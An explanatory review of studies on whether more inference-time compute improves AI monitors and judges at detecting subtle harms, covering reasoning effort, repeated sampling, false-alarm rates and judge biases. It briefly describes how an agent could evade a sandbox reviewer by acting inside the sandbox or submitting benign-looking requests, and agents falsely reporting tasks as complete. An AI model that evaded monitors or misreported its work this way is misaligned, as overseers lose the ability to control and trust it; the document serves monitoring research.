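# Does More Inference-Time Reasoning Help AI Monitors and Judges Detect Subtle Harms?

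## What does it mean to give a monitor or judge more compute?

Developers increasingly use AI systems to check other AI systems. One model writes code, answers questions or operates a computer, and a second model reads what the first produced and returns a verdict. A *monitor* reads another system's inputs, actions or reasoning and flags suspected harm. A *judge* scores an answer or picks the better of several. *Supervisor model* covers both where the difference does not matter. There is now too much of this work for people to do themselves. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's automatic code reviewer alone handled more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company in October 2025.

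*Inference-time compute* is the computation a model uses while it works, as opposed to the computation used to train it. The operator of a monitor or judge decides how much to use, and can increase it for a single suspicious item or for everything without waiting for a new model. The increase may or may not improve detection.

More compute might let a monitor think of inputs that break the code it is reviewing. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) presents CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to write critiques of code. In one example, a user wants a short function that opens a file but refuses any file outside one permitted directory. ChatGPT's solution checks whether the file's path begins with the name of that directory, which works on ordinary paths. CriticGPT pointed out that a different directory with a similar name would also pass the check,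 as could a link that leads elsewhere. The flaw is visible in the code, but a hurried reviewer will miss it because finding it requires thinking of an input that passes the check and still breaks the rule.

### Ways to spend more on one check

If the operator of that reviewer is willing to pay ten times as much per check, the most direct option is a longer *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Many models now have a *reasoning effort* setting that controls how long they reason. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) used this setting to vary how much GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, reasoned as a judge while keeping the prompt the same. For general-purpose models, it switched reasoning on and off through instructions, which is slightly less clean because the prompt also changes. With the file-path function, a longer chain gives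 the reviewer room to try awkward inputs one after another and revise its first impression.

*Parallel sampling* means running the same check several times and combining the verdicts, often by majority vote. It can help only because models choose their words with some randomness, so two checks of the same item may reach different verdicts. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that decide whether a computer-operating agent completed its task, and found that 6–9% of verdicts flipped when the same judge was re-run on the same recording. The rule for combining verdicts also matters. Flagging an item whenever any one check flags it increases false alarms as well as correct detections.

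A model can also handle a long record by summarising it in parts and then judging the summaries. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic does this for customers whose AI agents operate computers. A model first compresses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments), into a few hundred. It can then read hundreds of these summaries together, typically all those from one user. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can locate the step at which a long agent run went wrong, shows how many model calls this approach can take. Its method makes one call per segment, one to assemble an outline and one for the verdict, so a record in 20 segments takes 22 calls.

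*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) sorts the methods in the general literature into parallel, sequential and hybrid. CriticGPT in its usual configuration was a hybrid. It built critiques comment by comment, branching as it went, and a scoring model then chose among 28 candidates per input.

These forms of compute are not interchangeable, even when they use the same number of tokens. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested a Gemma3 model on long multi-step tasks, comparing chain-of-thought reasoning with majority voting over enough parallel samples to match its token count. Voting helped only marginally, and much less than reasoning did, although the paper notes that voting is highly competitive in mathematics. These were not monitoring tasks, so the result is only a reason to be wary of assuming that equal token counts have equal effects.

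Splitting also changes what the final reader sees. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory in AI agents, describes chunk-by-chunk summarising as lossy because concise text loses fine detail. Anthropic's staff checked for this and rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide about harm. Those figures are good, but they include summaries with minor omissions, and a summary might leave out a subtle flaw as minor.

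### Larger models and more evidence

People also loosely use "more compute" to mean using a larger model, which takes more computation per check. This differs from having a model reason for longer, because a larger model brings more knowledge and skill to the same reading, and most of that comes from compute used in training. McAleese and colleagues examined model size separately and found that larger models missed fewer planted bugs. By a naive extrapolation, matching the gain from training specifically for critique would have taken about 30 times the pre-training compute.

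Showing the monitor more evidence is different from letting it think longer. Earlier automatic code reviewers mostly saw only the lines that a change touched, with perhaps a little surrounding text. When Trębacz and colleagues let a GPT-5 reviewer look through the whole repository and run the code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. In the file-path case, the unsafe test might be in a helper function that the change calls but does not touch, and the monitor would not find it however long it thought about the changed lines.

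Studies often change several of these factors at once. In the same OpenAI post, GPT-5.1-Codex did better than GPT-5 at both finding real bugs and avoiding false alarms, but it also had special scaffolding and repository access, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the model, the scaffolding and the access. Tools make the factors even harder to separate, because a reviewer that opens ten more files both spends more tokens and sees more evidence.

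Sun and colleagues tested the effects of information and reasoning separately. Removing the text record of what the agent thought and did lowered their judges' accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average and flipped 22.7% of verdicts. A stronger thinking setting raised the weakest judge's accuracy by a few points and barely changed that of the best ones. If a study had supplied a fuller record and longer reasoning together, crediting the improvement to the reasoning would have been badly wrong.

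### Subtle harms, and harms that leave no trace

A *subtle harm* is a harm or flaw that a quick reading tends to miss even though evidence of it is present. Subtlety therefore depends on the reader. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and asked them to confirm that a model critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both them and the critics to find. Other contractors, with a median of five years of Python experience, spent around 50 minutes on each review and still caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the models did.

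A test set collected this way may overstate how much repeated readings help, because a bug that a critic misses in one of three attempts is just the kind that repetition catches.

Other flaws leave no trace in what the monitor reads, so extra reasoning can't help detect them. Whether a flaw leaves a trace depends on what the operator chooses to show the monitor. Sumers and colleagues give the example of an agent that clicks a button on a website. The click could be routine testing, or one of thousands in an advertising fraud. A monitor that reads one interaction at a time may have no evidence of the fraud, while one that reads the user's whole history has plenty.

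A deployed monitor may never see most of an agent's actions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a reviewer that approves or denies a coding agent's requests to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it may work freely. In their illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the reviewer. They warn that an agent hiding its intent could act inside the sandbox without being seen by the reviewer, or submit a request that looks benign.

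The two kinds are not always easy to tell apart from the outside. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that announce a task as complete when the state of the environment shows that it is not. Language-model judges detected these false successes poorly, and the paper recommends checking the environment directly where the stakes are high. But for the same amount of human review, simple classifiers based on word frequencies caught four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. The text therefore contained some signal that the judges were not using, so a miss alone doesn't show that the text held no clue.

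### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and precision

Three quantities describe how well a monitor detects.

- The **catch rate** is the share of truly harmful or flawed items that the monitor flags. Other names for it are recall and true positive rate.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of harmless items that it flags, also known as the false positive rate.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful or flawed.

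Let TP be the number of harmful items flagged, FN the harmful items missed, FP the harmless items flagged and TN the harmless items passed. The catch rate is TP / (TP + FN), the false-alarm rate is FP / (FP + TN), and precision is TP / (TP + FP). *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language-model monitors, reports the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, which is one minus the catch rate, and says a good monitor should keep both low.

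A monitor's catch rate means little alone, because a monitor can raise it just by flagging more. Axelsson (1999) observed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that a detector that flags everything has a catch rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%. McAleese and colleagues found that a critique was more likely to include the real bug the more claims it made, and that models which invented more bugs also caught more. If a reviewer reasons for longer and lists twelve possible problems instead of four, its catch rate will probably go up even if it understands the code no better. To tell whether a monitor has become more accurate or just flags more, one has to compare catch rates at the same false-alarm rate.

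Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be just as misleading. Sun and colleagues assembled a hard subset of 284 recorded runs, about 70% of which had failed. The best judge scored 69.7% on it, about the same as a judge that always answered "failed".

False alarms matter even more when harmful actions are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000,000 actions are harmful, and a monitor has a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The monitor flags 9 of the 10 harmful actions and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Precision is 9 / 1,009, or about 0.9%, so reviewers will go through more than a hundred alarms for each real one. The table varies the two rates.

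| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Precision at 90% catch rate | Precision at 100% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 8% | 9% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 47% | 50% |

Catching every harmful case hardly improves a monitor's precision, whereas the first tenfold cut in false alarms raises it roughly ninefold. Axelsson reached the same conclusion for a computer network with a million log records a day, 20 of which belonged to intrusions. Even with perfect detection, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would make a third of the alarms false, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would make about 98% of them false. He expected security officers to learn to ignore a system with so many false alarms. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argued that the problem remained two decades later.

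If longer reasoning removed nine in ten false alarms without changing the catch rate, that would be a large improvement, but a study that measured only catches would show no effect. OpenAI's code-review team deliberately gave up some recall for precision, reasoning that developers stop using a noisy reviewer. When Trębacz and colleagues varied that reviewer's inference compute, a small amount was enough to catch a large share of the known serious issues, and adding more mostly reduced false alarms. A cascade tries to exploit the same pattern by running a low-compute check on everything and a higher-compute check only on what the first one flags.

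### What a fair test needs

A test of how inference-time compute affects detection has to use the same model on the same evidence, vary only the compute, and score the verdicts against ground truth. It should report false alarms as well as correct detections.

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) comes fairly close. It tested how well models find the first faulty paragraph in a worked mathematics solution, using 3,400 solutions with human labels. The table gives the F1 scores for one model, QwQ-32B. F1 combines precision and recall into one figure out of 100.

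| How QwQ-32B read each solution | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| One reading of the whole | 74.5 |
| Eight readings, majority vote | 76.8 |
| Each step judged separately | 79.3 |
| Each step judged separately, with repeated votes | 82.0 |

The solutions averaged 7.56 steps, so reading them step by step took about as many calls as eight votes, and it scored higher. Taking eight votes on each step would require about 60 calls per solution. A 72-billion-parameter evaluator scored 78.3, but its developers had trained it for this task and it gave scores without writing any reasoning, so the gap between it and QwQ-32B is weak evidence about the effect of size alone. F1 also combines misses and false alarms, so the scores don't show catch rates at a fixed false-alarm rate. The evaluators were also looking for honest mistakes, such as algebra slips, rather than errors someone was trying to hide.

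Known ground truth is the hardest condition to meet. When flaws are planted, the labels are certain, but McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their planted bugs were more severe on average, and harder for people to spot, than the ones models make naturally. Flaws that people found earlier are more natural, but those people may have missed others. OpenAI's budget experiment used such a set, so if the reviewer reported a new flaw when given more time, there was no label to check it against. That could hide part of the benefit of extra compute.

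Real traffic contains too few dangerous cases to measure a catch rate, so the Auto-review team used synthetic ones. Their reviewer, running at low reasoning effort, correctly denied 90.3% of the synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Its 99.1% approval rate was measured on real internal requests. Because the two rates come from different populations, a precision calculated from them would be hard to trust.

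Fresh human labelling avoids most of these problems but takes a lot of time. Sun and colleagues had three people independently label each of 1,019 recordings and sent disagreements to two senior reviewers, which took roughly 800 hours. Chance can still distort the results. On the 284 hard recordings, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, as large as many of the gains that studies attribute to longer reasoning.

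## Do judges that reason longer give more accurate verdicts?

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If the verdict comes in the first few tokens, the judge can't work through a check with several steps first. A chain of thought lets it write down intermediate results and build on them.

A judge that can reason at length about the file-path function CriticGPT reviewed starts by restating the criterion that no input may open a file outside the permitted directory. It then derives its own answer, a check that finds the file's true location and compares whole directory names, and compares this with the candidate's simpler check. Finally, it tests a case where the two checks differ, a path in a directory with a similar name, which the candidate's check wrongly accepts.

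Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *JudgeLRM* that small judges they had trained by reinforcement learning showed behaviour of this kind, including verification, double-checking and locating errors. They also estimated what share of the items in each of five topic areas needed reasoning to judge. For every 10-point rise in that share, their 7-billion-parameter judge's lead over a conventionally fine-tuned one grew by about 2 points of F1. Five areas are very few to fit a line through, but the direction is what we would expect if the reasoning steps matter. Length alone did not help, since F1 fell from 75.1 to 71.3 when the team added a small training reward for chains of more than 120 tokens.

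### What reasoning cannot supply

A judge needs relevant knowledge to derive an answer. If it lacks information about the safe dose of a drug, it won't find the dose by reasoning for longer, and it may reach a wrong figure.

A judge given a vague criterion can restate it at length without identifying what to look for. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this by having judges write their own principles before scoring. On a hard set of chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1% with no principles, 75.9% with principles it wrote itself, and 77.8% when the team kept only the principles that had led to correct scores.

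Gemma-2-27B, a weaker judge, rose from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and to 68.0% with the filtered ones. On a test of instruction following, its own principles made no real difference (56.1% without, 55.8% with). The filtering relied on knowing the right answers, so an operator could not repeat it on live traffic. Still, the gain from filtering suggests that part of the difficulty was choosing what to look for, and that the judges could not do this reliably on their own.

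### The same model with reasoning on and off

Some models can answer either directly or after a chain of thought, so the same judge can be tested both ways. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* with three small Qwen 3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, keeping the content of the prompt the same. They used RewardBench, a benchmark whose items each have a prompt and two responses, one labelled as better. They gave every judge each pair in both orders.

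For the 4-billion-parameter model, thinking raised average accuracy from 79.1% to 89.7% and used 1.82 times as much computation. The effect on accuracy varied widely between kinds of item. The table shows the change in each model's accuracy with thinking, in percentage points.

| Model size | Ordinary chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | +19.1 | +2.1 | +0.3 | +18.8 |
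| 1.7 billion | +6.6 | +13.5 | +0.1 | +21.1 |
| 4 billion | +1.0 | +18.7 | +3.5 | +19.0 |

On ordinary chat, the gain from thinking shrinks as the model grows, because the largest model already gets 95% right without it. On hard chat, the gain increases with model size. The smallest model scores 46.6% even with thinking, which is worse than guessing, so it seems to lack the ability that reasoning depends on. Reasoning apparently helps most with items slightly too hard for the judge to get right without it.

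Thinking also turns some correct verdicts into wrong ones. On reasoning items, it changed 16.6% of verdicts from wrong to right and 1.7% from right to wrong. On safety items, the figures were 6.2% and 2.7%, so the judge lost nearly one correct verdict for every two it gained.

As one alternative to thinking, Jayarao and colleagues gave the non-thinking judge a reference answer written by a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 85.7% on reasoning items and from 60.1% to 70.3% on hard chat, about half the gain from thinking in each case. This fits the idea that much of the benefit of thinking comes from having an independent answer to compare with the candidate. Other additions improved accuracy less for the computation they used. Seven worked examples in the prompt added 4.5 points on average for about eight times the computation, and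 combining three quick verdicts added less than one point.

The pattern held outside English. On a multilingual version of the benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 84.45% with thinking and 75.57% without. Accuracy rose in all 23 language versions, from 4.8 points in simplified Chinese to 13.1 in Persian. Most of the improvement came from reasoning items (up 20.3 points) and hard chat (up 10.9), while accuracy on ordinary chat did not change. In simplified Chinese, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 96.3% to 85.2% with thinking. However, the team ran only a fifth of the benchmark, so the figures for one category in one language rest on few items.

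### When the gain is worth the tokens

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of comparison on Qwen 3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using three benchmarks of paired responses. They plotted the gain in accuracy against the number of tokens a judge uses with reasoning divided by the number it uses without. Mathematics and coding showed the largest gains relative to the extra tokens used. Accuracy improved little on safety and knowledge questions, and fell on some of them.

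Reasoning seems to add much more overhead in their results than in those of Jayarao and colleagues. On three datasets they used to build and test a router, reasoning took 3.4, 4.7 and 11.2 times as many tokens. Most of the gap is probably due to the different measures. Jayarao and colleagues counted arithmetic operations, including those spent reading the prompt. Both modes read the same prompt, which makes the ratio between them smaller. An operator who pays mainly for generated tokens should expect a ratio closer to the token figures.

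Zhang and colleagues also found that larger models had less to gain from reasoning. Reasoning is unnecessary when a judge reaches the same verdict with and without it. When the verdicts differ, picking the right one adds accuracy, but larger judges were already right more often without reasoning. This is compatible with the steady ten-point average gain that Jayarao and colleagues saw between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, since their smallest model could not use reasoning on the harder items. But it means that neither result is strong evidence about frontier models. A large judge may gain nothing more from reasoning on these benchmarks but still benefit from it on harder material.

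In individual cases, reasoning helped when the judge had something to verify, such as an intermediate step in a proof. It was redundant when the better response was obvious from surface features, and it sometimes made verdicts worse because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

Since reasoning is worthwhile on only some items, Zhang and colleagues built a router called RACER that selects whether to use it for each item. A small neural network takes a numerical representation of the prompt and the two responses, without any verdict, and outputs a probability of using reasoning. They train the router to maximize expected accuracy while keeping average compute within a budget *C*, where a verdict without reasoning uses 1 unit.

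To enforce the budget, the method puts a price λ on computation. Let Δr be the increase in the chance of a correct verdict if the judge reasons about an item, and Δc the extra cost. Leaving out the adjustments for changing data, the ideal rule is:

P(reason) / P(don't reason) = exp((Δr − λΔc) / β)

The constant β controls how random the choice is. If λ is 0.02 and reasoning uses 4 extra units (Δc = 4), then λΔc is 0.08, and reasoning becomes the more likely choice only if Δr, the gain in the chance of a correct verdict, exceeds 8 percentage points. The router can't observe Δr on a new item, so it has to learn from past items which kinds of text tend to benefit from reasoning.

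A router that stays within its compute budget in training can exceed it in deployment if real traffic differs from the training data. RACER therefore trains on a pessimistic weighting of the data. When it estimates accuracy, it gives extra weight to items on which the verdicts were wrong, and when it estimates compute use, it gives extra weight to items that used more compute.

On data like its training set, the router was at least as accurate as reasoning every time, and often more accurate, with about half the compute. On benchmarks it had not trained on, it did better than turning reasoning on at random for the same share of cases. It beat the best of three earlier routers by only 0.6 to 1.1 points. Raising the budget soon stopped helping. With the 4-billion-parameter judge, accuracy rose from 85.5% at a budget of 2 to 86.7% at 3, and was the same at 4.

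Using such a router for monitoring poses a problem because it selects a mode based on how an item looks, and subtle harms tend to look routine. A router trained to reserve reasoning for visibly difficult mathematics could send a disguised harm straight to the quick mode. This is a guess based on how the method works, and testing it would require deliberately disguised items.

### Quick verdicts when the judge has the answer

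In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) asked small judges to mark answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions as correct or incorrect, once with a limit of 10 tokens and once with a limit of 8,192. Thirteen judges could work under both limits, and each made 64,824 judgements per setting. The results at first seem to contradict the findings above. The table shows overall accuracy for five of the thirteen judges.

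| Judge | Up to 10 tokens | Up to 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.5% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.5% | 87.9% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 89.6% | 87.2% |

Reasoning made the weaker judges much more accurate, but the two best lost about two points. On mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges were more accurate when they gave quick verdicts, typically by 2 to 7 points on a given dataset, although other studies found the largest gains from reasoning in this area. On general reasoning, 8 of the 13 were more accurate with the long reasoning limit. Qwen3-4B rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

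The mathematics result is probably due to the judges having been given the correct answer. Deriving the answer usually takes the most work in judging a calculation, but these judges only had to check whether two numbers matched, and a long chain of thought gave them chances to go wrong. Laddha and colleagues suggest that commonsense questions are harder to settle in ten tokens. That explanation is less convincing, because the judges had the correct answers to those questions too.

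The scoring may also have counted against careful judges. A program set the ground truth by comparing the student's final answer with the official one, so a judge that rejected a solution for a faulty step was marked wrong if the final answer happened to be right. That rejection would be correct if the goal were to find hidden flaws. Laddha and colleagues don't say how often this happened.

The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the token limit, because the instructions changed with it. The short prompt told judges to look only at the final answer, while the long one asked for step-by-step reasoning. The comparison included no intermediate limits, so it is unclear whether 200 tokens would have given most of the benefit.

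In tests of open-ended quality, reasoning brought a judge's scores closer to those of much larger models but not to people's ratings. On 80 conversations, the scores of Phi-4-Reasoning, which always reasons before answering, had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the larger models' scores, compared with 0.21 for ordinary Phi-4. On summaries that people had rated, the correlation with those ratings was 0.48 for the reasoning version and 0.52 for the ordinary one.

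### Low and medium effort in current models

The judges discussed so far are small, and most are at least a year old. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. Each judge graded 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects. The study combined each model with three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort, low and medium, for a total of 60 judge designs.

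Average accuracy across the designs was 96.5%. Changing the effort setting shifted accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on average. The same change shifted leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer, by 2.3 points. Neither difference was statistically significant. Changing the model shifted accuracy by 1.2 points and leniency by 23.2. More detailed instructions left accuracy almost unchanged but reduced leniency from 81.3% under the shortest prompt to 52.4% under the longest.

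This is the best available evidence on how effort affects current judges, but the test left very little room for reasoning to improve accuracy. As in the previous study, the judges saw the verified answer. For 553 of the 600 items, the ground truth was whatever at least 90% of the 60 designs had agreed on. If low effort caused most judges to make the same mistake and medium effort did not fix it, the test would record the verdicts at both effort levels as correct. The test would also tend to miss an error that only medium effort could catch, unless the judges disagreed enough to send the item to a person.

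The remaining 47 items, which the researchers resolved by hand, are more informative. Switching the reasoning effort changed the verdict on 13.5% of them, but accuracy moved by only 0.3 points, so the corrections and new mistakes nearly cancelled out. Rerunning the judge at the same setting would probably produce some of those changes too.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend low reasoning effort, along with other cheap settings. That seems sensible for marking answers against an answer key, but it would be a mistake to apply the advice to a monitor that has no key. The study also didn't test high effort.

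### Does reasoning make judges less biased?

A judge is biased if something irrelevant, such as the order or length of the responses, affects its verdict. In principle, reasoning should help, because a judge that has checked the content needs such cues less. Jayarao and colleagues tested this on 1,000 RewardBench items with the 4-billion-parameter model. They measured consistency, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after an irrelevant change.

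| Irrelevant change | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the responses | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claiming that 90% of people prefer one response | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Naming a supposed author, such as ChatGPT | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Making the worse response longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Thinking improved the result in every row of the table, but not for every kind of item. The improvement in resisting order effects came mainly from reasoning items, where consistency rose from 76.4% to 96.4%. On hard chat it reached only 80.0%, so the judge still changed its verdict on a fifth of those pairs when the answers swapped places. With named authors, thinking lowered consistency on hard chat by two points. The judge seems to stop relying on irrelevant cues only when it has something definite to verify.

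Consistency is an imperfect measure because a judge can be consistently wrong. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, avoided this problem by measuring what share of initially correct verdicts became wrong after they introduced 12 kinds of bias into pairs of responses. The overall share was 35.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 11.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 12.3% for o4-mini, three models with strong reasoning abilities. The team concluded that reasoning helps judges resist bias.

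Their own figures weaken that conclusion. Kimi-K2-Instruct, a large model that answers without a long reasoning stage, scored 12.4%, almost the same as o4-mini. The models were trained differently, so general ability could account for much of the gap with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Jayarao and colleagues' comparison with reasoning turned on and off is better evidence that reasoning itself contributes, although it covers only one small model.

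Zhou and colleagues also found that biases towards length, position and attractive formatting persisted across the judges they tested. Length bias was the clearest example among the reasoning models. Making the worse response longer overturned 30.5% of o4-mini's correct verdicts and 22.5% of DeepSeek-R1's, against 13.0% for Kimi-K2-Instruct. Position affected the three reasoning models less, at 7.9% to 9.6%, against 25.4% for Kimi-K2-Instruct. An operator should therefore still show paired responses in both orders and not expect a longer chain of thought to remove a preference for long answers.

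Longer reasoning can also make a judge's accuracy depend more on how it is prompted. Laddha and colleagues added instructions to their judges' prompts that set a persona, such as a strict or lenient grader. With a 10-token limit, Phi-4-mini's accuracy varied by 1.1 points across six personas. With the long limit, it varied by 11.7 points, mostly because the strict persona led the model to reject correct answers. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, however, the range fell from 10.5 points to 6.2 with more reasoning.

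### Correctness and preference are not harm

Most of these tests measure whether a judge can pick the better of two responses or tell whether an answer is correct. In a paired comparison, one response must be worse, but a monitor usually has to determine whether anything is wrong with a single item, and most of the items it checks are harmless. Accuracy on pairs therefore doesn't show what share of harmful items a monitor would catch at a given false-alarm rate. Leniency is more informative because it separates accepting something bad from rejecting something good, but it measures only the mix of a judge's errors, not how many it makes.

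The safety items in RewardBench are the closest these studies come to testing judgments about harm, and reasoning helped least on them. Thinking raised accuracy by 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points in English and by 4.4 in the multilingual test. A written rubric helped much more. With the rubric, the 4-billion-parameter judge improved from 84.2% to 95.3% on safety items, compared with 87.7% with thinking, and used less computation. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge improved from 71.6% to 84.5% with the rubric and barely changed with thinking. Only the smallest judge got worse with the rubric.

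Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the nature of the task. Their rubrics listed what a correct refusal contains and penalised both hedging and refusing harmless requests. Without a rubric, the judge has to guess what the policy allows, and thinking longer doesn't provide that information. Their main comparison did not test a rubric combined with thinking, and the two might work better together than either does alone.

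Even these items mainly test whether a judge can tell a good response to a sensitive request from a bad one, not whether it can find a harm that is hard to see. For harms that depend on where a policy draws the line, the results suggest writing the policy down before trying longer reasoning. Longer reasoning could plausibly help judges find security holes in code, because they have to trace what the code does, much as they do in the coding problems where reasoning helped most. But the benchmarks measure ordinary mistakes, not code written to get past a reviewer.

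## Do repeated readings catch more hidden flaws?

An operator can use parallel sampling to run several ordinary readings of the same item instead of one longer reading. Whether this catches more flaws depends on how the operator combines the verdicts and whether the readings miss different flaws.

### Combining independent readings

Suppose each reading flags a flawed item with probability *p* and a sound item with probability *q*, and that the readings are independent. Under an *any-flag rule*, the monitor flags an item if at least one of *n* readings does. A single reading misses a flaw with probability 1 − p, so all n readings miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. This gives:

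catch rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Under a *majority rule*, more than half of the n readings have to flag the item. The probability that exactly k of them do is C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k readings out of n. Adding this up for every k above n/2 gives the catch rate, and the same sum with q in place of p gives the false-alarm rate. Each sum is an upper tail of a binomial distribution.

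Suppose each of five independent readings has a p = 0.30 chance of flagging a flawed item and a q = 0.02 chance of flagging a sound one. The any-flag rule catches 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83% of flaws, and raises false alarms on 9.6% of sound items. The majority rule catches only about 16% of flaws, the sum of the chances of three, four and five flags (13.2%, 2.8% and 0.2%). That is roughly half as many as a single reading catches, but the majority rule raises false alarms on only about one in 13,000 sound items.

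| Readings | Any-flag: caught | Any-flag: false alarms | Majority: caught | Majority: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 30% | 2% |
| 3 | 66% | 5.9% | 22% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 83% | 9.6% | 16% | under 0.01% |
| 9 | 96% | 17% | 10% | under 0.01% |

Majority voting amplifies whatever a single reading usually does. If each reading had a 70% chance of catching a flaw, a majority of five readings would catch 84% of flaws. When that chance is below 50%, each extra pair of readings makes the majority less likely to catch the flaw. Majority voting is therefore usually the wrong rule for finding subtle harms, though it is a good way to remove false alarms.

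The any-flag rule lowers precision. In the example, it produces 2.8 times as many catches but 4.8 times as many false alarms, so precision falls by about 40% where harmful items are rare. An operator can also choose an intermediate threshold. Requiring two flags out of five catches 47% of flaws with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, which is better than a single reading on both measures. If readings really were independent, there would be little reason to rely on just one.

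### Readings that share mistakes

Repeated runs of a model on the same item are separate random draws, but some flaws are easy for the model to catch and others are nearly invisible to it. Each flaw *i* therefore has its own probability p_i of being caught in a single reading, and the any-flag catch rate after n readings is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^n over all the flaws. For more than one reading, this average is lower than 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the average of the p_i, unless all flaws are equally hard.

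Mistakes that repeated readings share in this way are called *correlated errors*. If the first reading misses a flaw, that is evidence that the flaw is hard for this model to catch, so the second reading will probably miss it too.

Repeated readings can help much less than the average catch rate suggests. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of finding each flaw of one kind on each reading and never finds flaws of another kind, and the two kinds are equally common. Its average catch rate is 30%, but five readings with the any-flag rule catch 49% of flaws, not the 83% expected if every flaw had a 30% chance of being found each time. If the model always finds the same 30% of flaws and never finds the rest, five readings catch exactly what one does.

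Variation between flaws also affects majority voting. Suppose each reading has a 60% chance of catching any given flaw in one half of the set and no chance of catching those in the other half. A majority vote of five readings then catches 34% of all flaws, slightly more than the 30% caught by a single reading, because the model catches the flaws it can find more than half the time. An operator who knows only the average catch rate can't tell which rule is better. False alarms are also correlated, because some sound items look suspicious on every reading. The any-flag rule therefore usually produces fewer false alarms than the formula predicts.

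### How far the gains fall short

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested whether repeated readings catch more defects in short Python functions written by a small Claude model. Hidden tests determined which functions were defective. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, read each function eight times, covering 110 defective functions that had passed the visible tests and 150 correct ones. One reading caught 10.7% of the defective functions. When a flag from any of the eight readings counted, the model caught 30.0% but also flagged 16.0% of the correct functions. The eighth reading still added 1.9 percentage points to the share caught, but eight statistically independent readings would have caught about 60%.

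Errors in scientific papers are harder to find. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong et al., 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 published papers containing 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged. Ten models read every paper eight times. The best, OpenAI's o3, found 18.4% of the errors in one run and 37.8% in at least one of four runs. Only 6.1% of its reports matched a known error, so a reader would go through about 15 unmatched reports for each match.

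The table compares these results with what independent readings would have given. It also includes Dong's test on scientific code, which used 81 defective and 150 correct program steps.

| Test | Readings | Caught by one | Caught by any | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short functions (Dong) | 8 | 10.7% | 30.0% | 60% |
| Scientific code (Dong) | 8 | 61.7% | 72.8% | over 99.9% |
| Papers, o3 (Son and colleagues) | 4 | 18.4% | 37.8% | 56% |
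| Papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro (Son and colleagues) | 4 | 7.8% | 25.9% | 28% |

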